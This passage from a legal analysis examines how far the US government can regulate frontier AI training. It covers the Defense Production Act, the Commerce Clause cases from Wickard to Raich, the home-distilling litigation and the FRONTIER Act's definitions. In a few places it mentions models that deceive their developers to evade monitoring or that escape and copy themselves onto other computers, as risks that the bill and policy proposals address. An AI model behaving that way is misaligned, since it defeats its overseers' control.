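Republican officials, libertarian commentators and technology lobbyists attacked Biden's use of the DPA, arguing in part that the Act concerns production, "not restriction". The Institute for Law & AI's memo calls this argument legally dubious. It also seems a weak objection to a reporting requirement, because a developer that files its report may train whatever it likes.

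A better version of the argument is that section 705 covers information for administering the DPA, which contains programmes for buying, subsidising and prioritising goods but none for making AI safe. An opponent could fairly question whether any decision under the Act depends on how well a chatbot can advise on viruses.

BIS argued in 2024 that defence manufacturers were building these models into their products, and that the government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing them, whether the models were reliable, and whether foreign adversaries could tamper with them. The Act's definition of national defence also helps BIS, since it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and a model that can attack a power grid is relevant to both.

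The phrase "in his discretion" also matters, because *Loper Bright* leaves such grants of discretion in place. A judge would probably accept questions about cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, but questions about a model's political bias, for example, would be much harder to connect to the Act.

The President can survey an industry under section 705 without declaring a national emergency, and BIS has carried out its surveys in ordinary years. Critics who also argued that AI was not a national emergency confused the DPA with IEEPA, which does require a declaration.

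The Institute for Law & AI is more concerned that the duty was open-ended. A normal survey describes an industry at one point in time, whereas developers would have had to keep reporting indefinitely. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to peacetime surveys, saying that collecting such data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. The Institute does not treat his remark as binding, but it considers Biden's use of section 705 unusually aggressive for peacetime.

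The text of the Act favours the government on whether it can require repeated reports. The President may "require such reports" as are necessary or appropriate, and nothing limits this to one report per company. Officials have used the power for one-off surveys for decades, but that is only modest evidence that Congress allowed nothing more. But section 705 also requires someone in authority to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and to make sure that no agency already has adequate data, which is easier for a single questionnaire than for continuous reporting. BIS could reduce the legal risk by issuing a new survey each year with a stated purpose, although it would then learn about some training runs only after they had finished.

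Two other objections look less promising. The major questions doctrine is a poor fit for a rule that requires 15 companies to answer questions. Free-speech limits on forced disclosure probably matter less for confidential reports than for reports companies must publish. Nobody had sued when the Institute wrote its memo, and the revocation removed the reason to sue.

### Title I and the power to direct production

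Title I of the DPA is a much stronger power. It lets the government make a company accept a contract and perform it before its other work. Under BIS regulations, an agency can rate a contract "DO" or "DX". A DX order takes precedence over a DO order, and both take precedence over unrated orders. If a lab that buys its own chips had ordered 32,500 of them and the Pentagon then placed a DX order for 20,000 of the same type, the supplier would have to fill the Pentagon's order first. The lab's training run might start months late, even though the government had not regulated the lab.

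According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), agencies routinely use these priority ratings in defence procurement, including for software. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies also used them to obtain masks, ventilators and supplies for making vaccines.

The President may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. In the Korean War the government used this power to ration metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian buyers. The Institute for Law & AI writes that no one has used the power since the end of the Cold War, but Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as a use of it. Both regard its limits as largely untested.

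The Institute describes how the government could use Title I as a partial licensing system for AI. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met BIS's safety requirements, or order other developers to prioritize work other than dangerous models. Both uses would be unprecedented, and the Institute thinks they are unlikely. Before controlling the general distribution of chips in the civilian market, the President would also have to find that they are scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. A President who was worried about unsafe training but had enough chips for the military would struggle to make that finding honestly.

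### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the Pentagon would invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted its terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had originally agreed to limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in its contract with Anthropic, but in January Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Rozenshtein assumes that Hegseth was threatening to use Title I, which would have gone far beyond Biden's reporting duty.

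The threat raised the question whether the government can make a company supply something it does not sell. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have said that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, disagrees, arguing that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it wanted one. Rozenshtein adds that the major questions doctrine supports Baker's reading.

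BIS's regulations also give Baker some support. By default, a company may reject a rated order if it does not supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. But Commerce can direct otherwise in both cases, so a company cannot rely on these rules against a determined administration.

Much then depends on what counts as a new product. If the Pentagon had demanded the existing Claude model without the contractual restrictions, it would have argued that this was the same product, with the same weights, on different terms, and that the President may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would have replied that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold an unrestricted Claude to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though not decisively,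 which seems right for a model that Anthropic already supplied to the Pentagon.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's one textual argument would have been that the DPA defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item.

Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their jurisdiction. In one case a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government the authority it sought. The DPA, by contrast, expressly authorises compulsion, so the government would have started from a stronger position against Anthropic, but a court might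 still have refused to make engineers build something their company opposed.

The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a DPA order, so no court has settled either question. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed what Anthropic did. The threat was also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's claim that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, since a DPA order would have treated Anthropic's technology as essential to national defence.

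The same arguments would protect an owning lab better than they protected Anthropic. Suppose the Pentagon ordered such a lab to provide access to a model it had trained for internal use. By default, the lab could reject the order because it supplies the model to no one and has no regular terms of sale. If Commerce overrode that default, the lab could raise the strongest form of Baker's objection. The government would face the same difficulty if it ordered the lab to accept a contract for safety testing. Title I works best against companies that already sell what the government wants, while section 705 applies equally well to a lab that sells nothing.

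### Whether the DPA is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. The Act lapsed briefly in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025) and later to 30 September. On 2 September, President Trump signed a temporary funding act (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Section 2004 of that act moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December 2026 and changed none of its powers (Congressional Record, 2026).

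The DPA was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but due to expire within days. Congressional negotiators were working on another funding package to last until late March and discussing whether to include the annual defence policy bill, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. They could extend the DPA in the same package, as Congress did in September. The administration has good reason to want an extension, because it has been using the Act to finance energy projects, including $42 million in October for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026).

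A lapse would end the government's power to issue new orders under Title I, but its effect on section 705 is less clear. Section 705 lets the President collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the expiry clause does not list section 705 among its exceptions. A company surveyed during a lapse could argue that the power had ended, and the government would point to the two extra years.

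Section 708 is one of the few provisions that would clearly survive. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, but not compel any company to join. Companies that do join have a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI developers could use Section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, or to agree on a pace for increasing the size of training runs.

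The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would renew the expiring powers until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by August. In June, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) proposed adding it to the defence policy bill. Like the pending export bills, the DPA bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

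The bill would make Title I harder to use. The President would have to consider an order "necessary", rather than just "appropriate". The bill would also require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes this requirement as a condition on any use of Title I's priority powers. However, the bill inserts it into the subsection that currently limits control over the civilian market for a material, so a President could argue that an order to a single company, such as the one Hegseth threatened, would still not require an emergency.

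The government could not control the general distribution of a material for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. This would rule out a permanent licensing system based on allocating chips.

The bill would change section 705 much less. It would raise the maximum fines for refusing to provide information and for disclosing confidential answers from $10,000 to $100,000, and bar the President from using the section to obtain sensitive personal data. It would also add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would give BIS a firmer basis for asking developers about biological risks. A new subcommittee would study the effects of emerging technologies, probably including AI, on national defence. But the bill would not restore the reports that Biden required, so Commerce would still have to decide to ask for them.

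## Training for one's own use and the reach of the Commerce Clause

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government question "any person", but Congress can give the President only powers that Congress has itself. Its power to regulate economic activity usually comes from the Commerce Clause. A lab that buys chips in Texas, trains on them in its own building and keeps the model for internal use doesn't obviously take part in interstate or foreign commerce. No court appears to have decided whether Congress can regulate such a lab, so the best guidance comes from older cases about people who grew crops for their own use.

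Those cases suggest that Congress can almost certainly regulate a lab that buys its chips. Congress can probably also regulate a lab that makes everything itself, but that power depends heavily on *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), which an Ohio brewpub owner has asked the Supreme Court to overrule.

### From home-grown wheat to home-grown marijuana

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court sorted what Congress may regulate under the Commerce Clause into three categories:

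1. the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways and shipping routes
2. the instrumentalities of interstate commerce, such as trucks and aircraft, and people or things moving in it
3. activities that substantially affect interstate commerce

Congress can regulate a truckload of chips going from Oregon to Texas because the chips are moving in interstate commerce. Once a lab has installed them, the government generally has to show that training substantially affects interstate commerce.

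The Court took its broadest early view of such effects in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). A federal statute limited how much wheat each farm could grow, to keep the price up. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, was allotted 11.1 acres but sowed 23, and he owed a penalty of $117.11 on the 239 excess bushels he harvested. He sold part of his wheat and used the rest for feed, flour and seed. He argued that Congress could not regulate wheat that never left his farm.

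The Court ruled unanimously against Filburn. A farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any, and if the price rises he may sell what he has stored. Filburn's own effect on the market was trivial, but the Court added it to that of every other farmer in his position. The amount of wheat that farmers used at home varied by more than 20% of average production, enough to upset any attempt to control the price.

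For the next half century, the Court struck down no federal statute regulating private activity for exceeding this power. It finally did so in *Lopez*, after a student carried a handgun into a San Antonio high school despite a federal ban on guns near schools. The government argued that guns lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened pupils become less productive workers. Five of the nine justices rejected this argument because possessing a gun near a school was not economic activity and the ban was not part of a larger regulation of economic activity. They also objected that the government's reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything, including family life and what schools teach.

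*United States v. Morrison* (2000) concerned a federal right to sue over violence motivated by gender. Congress had gathered extensive evidence that such violence costs the economy money, which it had not done for the gun law, but the same five justices still struck the provision down. They would not let Congress regulate violent crime on the basis of its total economic cost, because that reasoning would let it regulate any crime.

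In *Raich*, the Court went the other way and upheld the federal ban on marijuana by 6 votes to 3. Diane Monson grew six marijuana plants at home to treat back pain, and Angel Raich used marijuana that two caregivers grew for her without charge. California allowed this, but federal law did not, and federal agents destroyed Monson's plants. Justice Stevens's majority opinion used a dictionary definition of economics as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities, which made growing marijuana for oneself an economic activity. Congress could reasonably fear that some home-grown marijuana would enter the illegal market, and that police would be unable to tell it from other marijuana. The Court considered the whole class of activities that Congress had chosen to regulate, and declined to exempt the patients.

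As Cato Institute's *Ream v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* notes in criticizing the test in *Raich*, the government need not prove that local activities substantially affect commerce, only that Congress had a "rational basis" for thinking so. Justice O'Connor warned in dissent that the majority's definition "threatens to sweep all of productive human activity into federal regulatory reach". The Center for Individual Rights (2026), a libertarian-leaning law firm, quotes this passage in its brief against the decision. Justice Scalia agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought Congress could regulate even non-economic local activity when a regulation of interstate commerce would otherwise fail.

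### A lab that buys its chips and keeps its model

Suppose the Texas lab bought its 32,500 H100s from a distributor in California for about $810 million, assuming a price of $25,000 each. The lab uses the finished model to write its own software and sells it to no one. Congress then requires anyone who trains with more than 10^26 operations to report the run.

This is an easy case under *Raich*. The lab is producing something with a large national market, since other developers sell access to models that write software. It doesn't matter that the lab will never sell its own model, because Monson was never going to sell her plants either. It also doesn't matter that Congress cares more about safety than about prices. In 1964 the Court let Congress use the Commerce Clause to ban racial discrimination in hotels because hotels served interstate travellers, even though Congress's purpose was largely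 moral.

*Wickard* supports the same result without the broad definition of economics. If the lab has 1,000 employees who would otherwise each spend $500 a month on a rival's model, its own model replaces purchases worth:

1,000 × $500 × 12 = $6 million a year

That is far more than the 239 bushels of wheat in Wickard v. Filburn, even without counting other labs. Training also creates demand for chips. A lab that used its model to trade shares or design products would affect markets even more directly, despite selling no access to the model.

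The comparison with wheat is weaker when a lab trains a model for a purpose that no commercial model serves, such as simulating the interior of stars. Filburn's wheat was interchangeable with any other wheat, but such a model replaces no purchases. The government would then have to rely on the lab's chip purchases, on *Raich*'s definition of production, or on the argument that it cannot run a reporting scheme if each lab may exempt itself by describing its model as unusual.

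Danger is a weak starting point for the government's Commerce Clause argument. The argument that an unsafe model could escape, damage computer networks and so harm the economy resembles the arguments about guns and violence that failed in *Lopez* and *Morrison*. It is stronger than those arguments, but only because training is itself an expensive productive activity. A statute would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge with findings about the markets for chips, computing power and models than with findings about catastrophe alone. The lab also can't rely on *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Five justices said in that case that Congress may not use the Commerce Clause to force people into a market, but the lab is already training models.

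### A lab that trades with nobody

A self-supplying lab, which makes its own chips and generates its own electricity, is perhaps as little involved in commerce as a company can be. A judge might well conclude that Congress can't regulate it under the Commerce Clause because it buys nothing.

Under *Wickard*, however, the lab affects interstate commerce because it buys nothing. By making 32,500 chips itself, it takes a large order away from Nvidia, and its model then takes business from companies that sell access to theirs. Aggregating these effects is difficult because Filburn was one of a great many farmers who used their own wheat, whereas there are no self-supplying labs at present and there would never be many. The government would have to argue either that a single lab's effect is large enough, which is plausible at this scale, or that the relevant class is all large training runs.

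Under *Raich*, Congress can regulate the broader class. If it regulates every training run above 10^26 operations, a court would ask whether Congress had a rational basis for regulating the whole class, most of which is plainly commercial. The government could add that an exempt lab might later leak its weights or start selling its chips. This closely follows the argument in *Raich* that marijuana grown for patients' own use could enter the illegal market.

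A defence lawyer would answer that *Raich* is different. Someone with six plants can easily supply the marijuana market, and police had good reason to worry about telling lawful marijuana from unlawful, but nobody would confuse a self-supplying lab with an ordinary Nvidia customer, the lawyer would say. That argument might persuade a court already sceptical of *Raich*, but a lower court has to follow the decision and would probably uphold the reporting duty.

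### Tying the duty to a chip that crossed a state line

Congress can make a statute much easier to defend by writing a jurisdictional element into the duty itself. This is a connection to interstate commerce that the government must prove in each case, such as that a gun had travelled between states. The law in *Lopez* had no such element until Congress added one in 1996, limiting the ban to guns that have moved in or otherwise affect interstate commerce. Federal appeals courts have since upheld the amended law.

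The connection to interstate commerce can be slight. In *Scarborough v. United States* (1977), police had found four guns in the bedroom of a man with a felony conviction. A federal statute made it a crime for felons to possess guns "in commerce or affecting commerce". Scarborough argued that his possession had to be linked to commerce at the time, but the Court held that it was enough if the guns had at some time crossed a state line, no matter who had moved them or how long ago.

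A statute on AI could apply to anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold on chips that have moved in interstate or foreign commerce. The government could easily prove that the Texas lab's chips meet this condition, since they came from Taiwan by way of California. It would not have to show that the model replaced any purchases. Federal law on child sexual abuse images similarly covers images produced with materials, such as a camera, that had crossed a state line, and appeals courts have upheld convictions for images that nobody sold or sent.

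*Scarborough* is less secure than its long use suggests. The Court decided what Congress meant in a 1968 statute, not how far Congress's constitutional power extends, and it ruled 18 years before *Lopez*. Lower courts have mostly treated the case as settling both questions. When the Court declined to hear a case about body armour in 2011, Justice Thomas objected that this reasoning would let Congress ban possession of French fries that had once been offered for sale across state lines. A court that shared his concern could still accept the jurisdictional element for AI training, because running a training job on a chip is a far more economic activity than a felon's possession of a gun.

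The self-supplying lab's chips have never moved in commerce. Congress could extend the element to raw materials and manufacturing equipment, which would cover any lab that bought a lithography machine from the Netherlands or copper from another state. A lab that obtained everything itself would still not be covered, and the government would have to rely on *Raich* instead.

### Foreign commerce and national defence

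Congress can also use its power over foreign commerce, which doesn't depend on trade among the states and covers the import of chips from Taiwan. Courts have tended to read that power broadly because the states have no competing role in foreign trade. Congress could require importers to register advanced chips and pass the registration duty on to buyers. That would cover nearly every lab that owns its chips today, but fewer as more chip factories open in the United States.

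Congress may also raise armies, maintain a navy and pass laws "necessary and proper" for doing so. These powers are a natural basis for asking labs about models that could attack military networks or help someone build a biological weapon, even if the labs don't engage in commerce. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which controls the production and possession of plutonium and enriched uranium whether or not anyone sells them. Congress supported the Act with findings about both national defence and interstate commerce.

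The defence powers have no clear limits in peacetime, so courts have reason to be careful with them. In 1948, after the fighting had ended, the Supreme Court upheld federal rent control because the war had caused the housing shortage. Justice Jackson agreed with the result but warned that the war power was dangerous, since politicians invoke it in haste and its effects linger. A duty to report models with military uses is much more closely connected to defence than rent control was. A general licensing requirement for large training runs, including runs for weather forecasting, would be harder to justify on defence grounds alone.

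### The home-distilling cases

A dispute over home distilling might change the law on home production. Federal law forbids distilling spirits in a house, or in a connected shed or yard, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Congress introduced the ban in the 1860s, when distillers were evading a tax that had reached $2 a gallon. A House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of all spirits escaped the tax.

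In April 2026 two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about this ban:

| | *McNutt* (Fifth Circuit) | *Ream* (Sixth Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 April 2026 | 21 April 2026 |
| Challengers | Four hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association | John Ream, a brewpub owner in Ohio |
| Result | The ban is unconstitutional | The ban is constitutional |
| Main reason | It stops people from making the spirits that Congress taxes, so it reduces revenue | It keeps stills where inspectors can find them, so it protects revenue |

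Both rulings concern Congress's power to tax and its power to pass laws necessary and proper for carrying out its other powers. According to The Tax Adviser's *Circuit courts split on home distilling ban*, the Sixth Circuit accepted that the taxing power alone could not support a ban, but found the ban a necessary and proper way of collecting the tax. The Fifth Circuit thought this reasoning would let Congress forbid almost any activity at home, including remote work, because it might conceal something taxable.

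Neither appeals court decided whether the Commerce Clause supports the ban. The trial judge in *McNutt* had held that it does not, and the government did not contest that part of the ruling on appeal. In the Ohio case, the government relied on *Raich* to argue that it does, but the Sixth Circuit did not need to decide the question.

Ream (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, then asked the Supreme Court to decide the commerce question as well, and to overrule *Raich* or at least hold that the commerce power does not cover "local, noncommercial conduct". Ream points out that the case closely resembles *Raich*, since both involve home production for personal use, but lacks the complications of drug policy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Supreme Court Should Hear Case Seeking to Overturn Gonzales v. Raich* (2025) supported an earlier request to overrule *Raich*, in a case about marijuana.

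The government did not want the Supreme Court to reconsider *Raich*. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) agreed that the Court should settle the conflict over the taxing power, but urged it to do so in *McNutt* and put Ream's petition on hold. The government said that it no longer relied on the commerce power and that no appeals court had ruled on the point. The department's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in *McNutt* therefore asks only whether the ban is necessary and proper for collecting taxes.

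In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, Ream (2026) called this an attempt to keep the Court from reviewing a vulnerable precedent. The government had not admitted that its commerce argument was wrong, and could raise it again if the case went back to the lower courts. The criticism is fair, but the government is also right that the Supreme Court usually waits for lower courts to rule on a question first.

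On 19 October 2026 the Court agreed to hear *McNutt*, as the government had asked, on the question the government had proposed. The Supreme Court's docket for *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026) lists the distillers' brief as due on 13 January 2027. In late November its docket for *John Ream, Petitioner v. Department of the Treasury, et al* (2026) still listed no decision on Ream's petition.

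### What the whisky ruling could change for AI

If the government wins *McNutt*, Congress will have a clearer route to regulating training through taxes. It could, for example, charge $1 for every 10^20 operations, so that a run of 10^26 would cost a developer $1 million, and require large runs to take place on registered premises open to inspectors. The spirits tax applies as soon as the spirit exists, even without a sale, so a tax on training could likewise cover a self-supplying lab. But the Sixth Circuit relied on decades of evasion when it upheld the ban, and the government stresses the same history, whereas training has no history of tax evasion because there is no federal tax on it.

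If the distillers win, Congress probably could not forbid training in certain places merely because untaxed runs would be easy to hide there. It could still tax training and require developers to register, keep records and file returns. Even the Fifth Circuit accepted that licensing distilleries and regulating how they make and bottle spirits help the government collect the tax. A tax return that states the size of each training run would give the government much of the information that President Biden's reporting duty did, without a dispute over the Commerce Clause. But Congress would have to design the measure as a real tax, which is politically harder than imposing a reporting duty.

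Neither result would directly change what the Commerce Clause allows, and *Raich* and *Wickard* would remain binding. The ruling could still affect them indirectly, because *Raich* also relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, and the Court has since cited the case when explaining how closely a law must fit its purpose. If the justices demand a closer fit in *McNutt*, the argument for regulating a self-supplying lab as part of a larger scheme would weaken, but the argument for regulating a lab that spends $810 million on chips would hardly weaken at all.

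A later decision to overrule or narrow *Raich* would matter much more, and its effect would depend on what replaced it. The Center for Individual Rights suggests, as a fallback, confining *Raich* to markets that Congress is trying to eliminate. Under that rule, the self-supplying lab would probably be free of federal regulation under the Commerce Clause, because Congress wants to supervise the market for AI models rather than eliminate it. The owning lab would still face *Wickard* and any jurisdictional element based on its chips.

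The brief's main proposal goes further by returning to what the brief considers the original meaning of commerce. It quotes Justice Thomas's definition, "selling, buying, and bartering, as well as transporting for these purposes", which excludes manufacturing and farming. Training is production, so under this definition Congress could regulate the lab's purchase of chips but could do little about training on chips the lab already had, except under its tax or defence powers. Such a ruling would also undermine many federal laws on labour, drugs and the environment, which makes it unlikely, even from a Court with several critics of *Raich*.

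### The FRONTIER Act's definitions

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a good test of how drafters handle these limits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July. It grew out of their wider Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The House sent the bill to two committees, and it faces the same January deadline as the other pending bills.

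The bill requires a connection to commerce in two of its definitions. A foundation model is a general-purpose model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started to train one.

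This wording reaches less far than the Constitution allows. When Congress wants to use its full power, it usually writes "affecting commerce", and the Supreme Court held in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001) that "in commerce" is narrower. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Court held that a private house was not "used" in commerce under a federal arson law, although its gas, insurance and mortgage came from out of state. The Texas lab clearly operates in interstate commerce, because it buys chips from California. It is less clear that the lab uses its model in interstate commerce if all its staff work in one building. Using a model in a business fits the wording better than living in a house does, and access from an office in another state would probably be enough to meet it. A self-supplying lab, by contrast, falls outside the definition of a developer however a court applies *Raich*.

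During its first large training run, a lab could also argue that no frontier model exists yet, because the model has not been used anywhere. A court would probably reject that argument, since the definition of a developer includes those who have only started training, and the bill expressly lets the government restrict "development". Congress could remove both doubts by covering models that someone trains or uses "in or affecting" commerce, and by adding the chip-based element described above.

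The bill does cover internal use, but most of its duties depend on a developer's size. It measures revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

| Duty | Developers covered | Applies to internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on a new model | All frontier developers | No, only when outsiders get access |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | Yes |
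| Register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yes |
| Send the government a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yes |
| Hire a licensed organisation to assess safety continuously | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Yes |
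| Obey emergency orders | All frontier developers | Yes |

A developer must exceed both amounts. A lab with no revenue could therefore spend $20 billion on training without having to publish a safety framework or tell the government about its internal use, unless something went badly wrong. A spending test alone would spare start-ups, which is presumably the purpose of the revenue test.

The bill's drafters tried to cover labs inside larger companies by counting affiliates' revenue, but they defined an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this omits a parent that owns its lab directly. The omission looks like a mistake, since corporate statutes normally cover both direct and indirect control, and it would be easy to correct.

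The bill never mentions self-improving research, in which a developer uses its models to design and train their successors. It covers such work only as a form of internal use and for certain dangers. The regular risk summaries must cover "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and this materially raises the catastrophic risk, the developer must report it as an incident. But a developer need not disclose how much of its research AI now does, or how fast its models are improving as a result.

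The emergency orders come closer to addressing self-improvement. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be the first general federal power to stop a training run. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs or weights, so the lab could not continue with such a successor. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final order for 90 days, which could be renewed. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

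The same section would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might have prevented the June letter to Anthropic, although Commerce could reply that the letter was based on a different ground, foreign military intelligence.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. A self-supplying lab that received a provisional order could immediately argue in court that Congress has no power over it, but would have to wait for the final order to argue that it does not operate in interstate commerce and that the bill does not cover it.

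## Duties on those who do nothing and conditions on those who trade

A lab that trains a model for its own use is doing something that Congress can regulate, but it is harder for Congress to regulate someone who neither trains models nor supplies the means to train them. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a case about health insurance, five Supreme Court justices concluded that Congress can't use the commerce power to make people enter a market.

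Companies that do trade complain instead that the government asks too much in return for a licence or a contract. The usual answer is that they are free to decline. Courts accept this for some kinds of trade but not others.

### The health insurance mandate

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance from 2014 or make a payment with their tax return. It also stopped insurers from turning away sick applicants or charging them more. Without the mandate, healthy people could have waited until they fell ill to buy insurance, which would have driven up premiums for everyone else.

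Chief Justice Roberts thought the commerce power couldn't support the mandate. In passages excerpted by Insurance Journal (2012), he wrote that the framers gave Congress the power "to regulate commerce, not to compel it". The government had argued that nearly everyone eventually needs health care. Roberts replied that "prophesied future activity" does not let Congress dictate what a person does today. Everyone buys food too, he reasoned, and on the government's theory Congress could order people to buy vegetables because poor diets raise medical costs. He noted that even the farmer in *Wickard* had already been growing wheat. Four other justices reached the same conclusion in a joint dissent.

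Justice Ginsburg, writing for the remaining four, thought that uninsured people were already active in the market for health care. In 2008 they received care worth $116 billion, and providers went unpaid for $43 billion of it, so other patients paid more. The National Constitution Center summarises a similar argument that Judge Jeffrey Sutton made in an earlier appeal. He saw little difference between activity and inactivity in this setting, because everyone eventually needs health care and people without insurance have chosen either to pay their own bills or to hope that somebody else will.

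As Driesen points out in *Inactivity, Deregulation, and the Commerce Clause*, the distinction between activity and inactivity depends heavily on how a lawyer describes the facts. The same person can be described as "failing to buy insurance," which is inactivity, or "paying for medical care out of pocket," which is activity. Congress also often orders people to do things they weren't doing before. It made hotels admit Black guests they had turned away and employers bargain with unions they had ignored. But those hotels and employers were already in business, whereas the insurance mandate applied to people whether or not they were doing anything commercial.

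Lawyers disagree about whether the commerce reasoning in *NFIB* binds lower courts. Lower courts have to follow the parts of a Supreme Court decision that were necessary to the result, but not side remarks, called dicta. Driesen considers the commerce reasoning dicta because the mandate survived as a tax. Roberts had anticipated this objection, explaining that the Act read most naturally as an order to buy insurance and that he considered the tax reading only because the commerce power couldn't support such an order.

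The split in votes makes it unclear whether Roberts's reasoning on commerce is formally binding. According to Willamette Law Online's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the four liberal justices joined the part of his opinion on taxation but not the part on commerce. Yet the taxation part states that the Court "today holds" that people who abstain from an activity are protected from regulation under the Commerce Clause. The Center for Individual Rights treats Roberts's opinion as controlling. In its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026), the Department of Justice now also accepts that Congress lacks the power to regulate inactivity under the interstate part of the clause, citing Roberts. A lower court would very probably follow him either way.

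### Four possible duties

Suppose Congress relied on the commerce power to impose four duties related to AI:

| Duty | What brings someone under it | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Register any stock of 1,000 or more advanced chips | Owning the chips | Own fewer |
| Test a model before internal use | Putting the model to use | Leave it unused |
| Insure a training run against harm to others | Starting a large run | Don't start one |
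| Join and pay for a scheme that monitors computers for escaped AI models | Nothing in particular | None |

Registration has the weakest legal basis of the first three, because owning something is barely an activity. The Supreme Court held in *Lopez* that having a gun near a school isn't economic activity. A thousand H100s are easier to connect to commerce, since they cost $25 million at the price assumed earlier and hardly anyone would buy them for a non-commercial reason. The connection is harder to show if the chips sit unplugged in a warehouse after their owner has gone bankrupt. Even then, the owner has already bought the chips, so the government needn't rely on a prediction that the owner will enter the market. Congress could avoid most of the argument by attaching the duty to buying, selling or running the chips instead of owning them.

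The testing duty requires extra work from a lab only if it wants to use its model. Federal law similarly requires coal mine operators to check for methane before a shift goes underground. *NFIB* doesn't threaten that rule, because the rule doesn't apply to a company that isn't running a mine. A lab that trained a model and shelved it before the AI law took effect would not have to test the model until it put it to use.

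The insurance duty looks most like the one in *NFIB*, since both require people to buy insurance. But interstate trucking companies must already carry at least $750,000 of liability cover, and nuclear plant operators must insure against accidents. Developers could avoid the duty by not training, just as trucking companies can avoid theirs by giving up haulage. If no insurer would cover large runs, the duty would effectively ban them. That would be a serious objection to the policy, but Congress can ban commercial activities as well as regulate them.

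The monitoring scheme has no such trigger. It would cover a retired teacher who owns a laptop and has never used AI. The government might argue that she will probably use it one day, but Roberts rejected that kind of prediction as a basis for regulation. It might also argue that an escaped model could copy itself onto her laptop and attack other people's computers from there. That is a better reason for the policy, but it doesn't make her a participant in commerce. Roberts objected to regulating people "precisely because they are doing nothing", as the scheme would.

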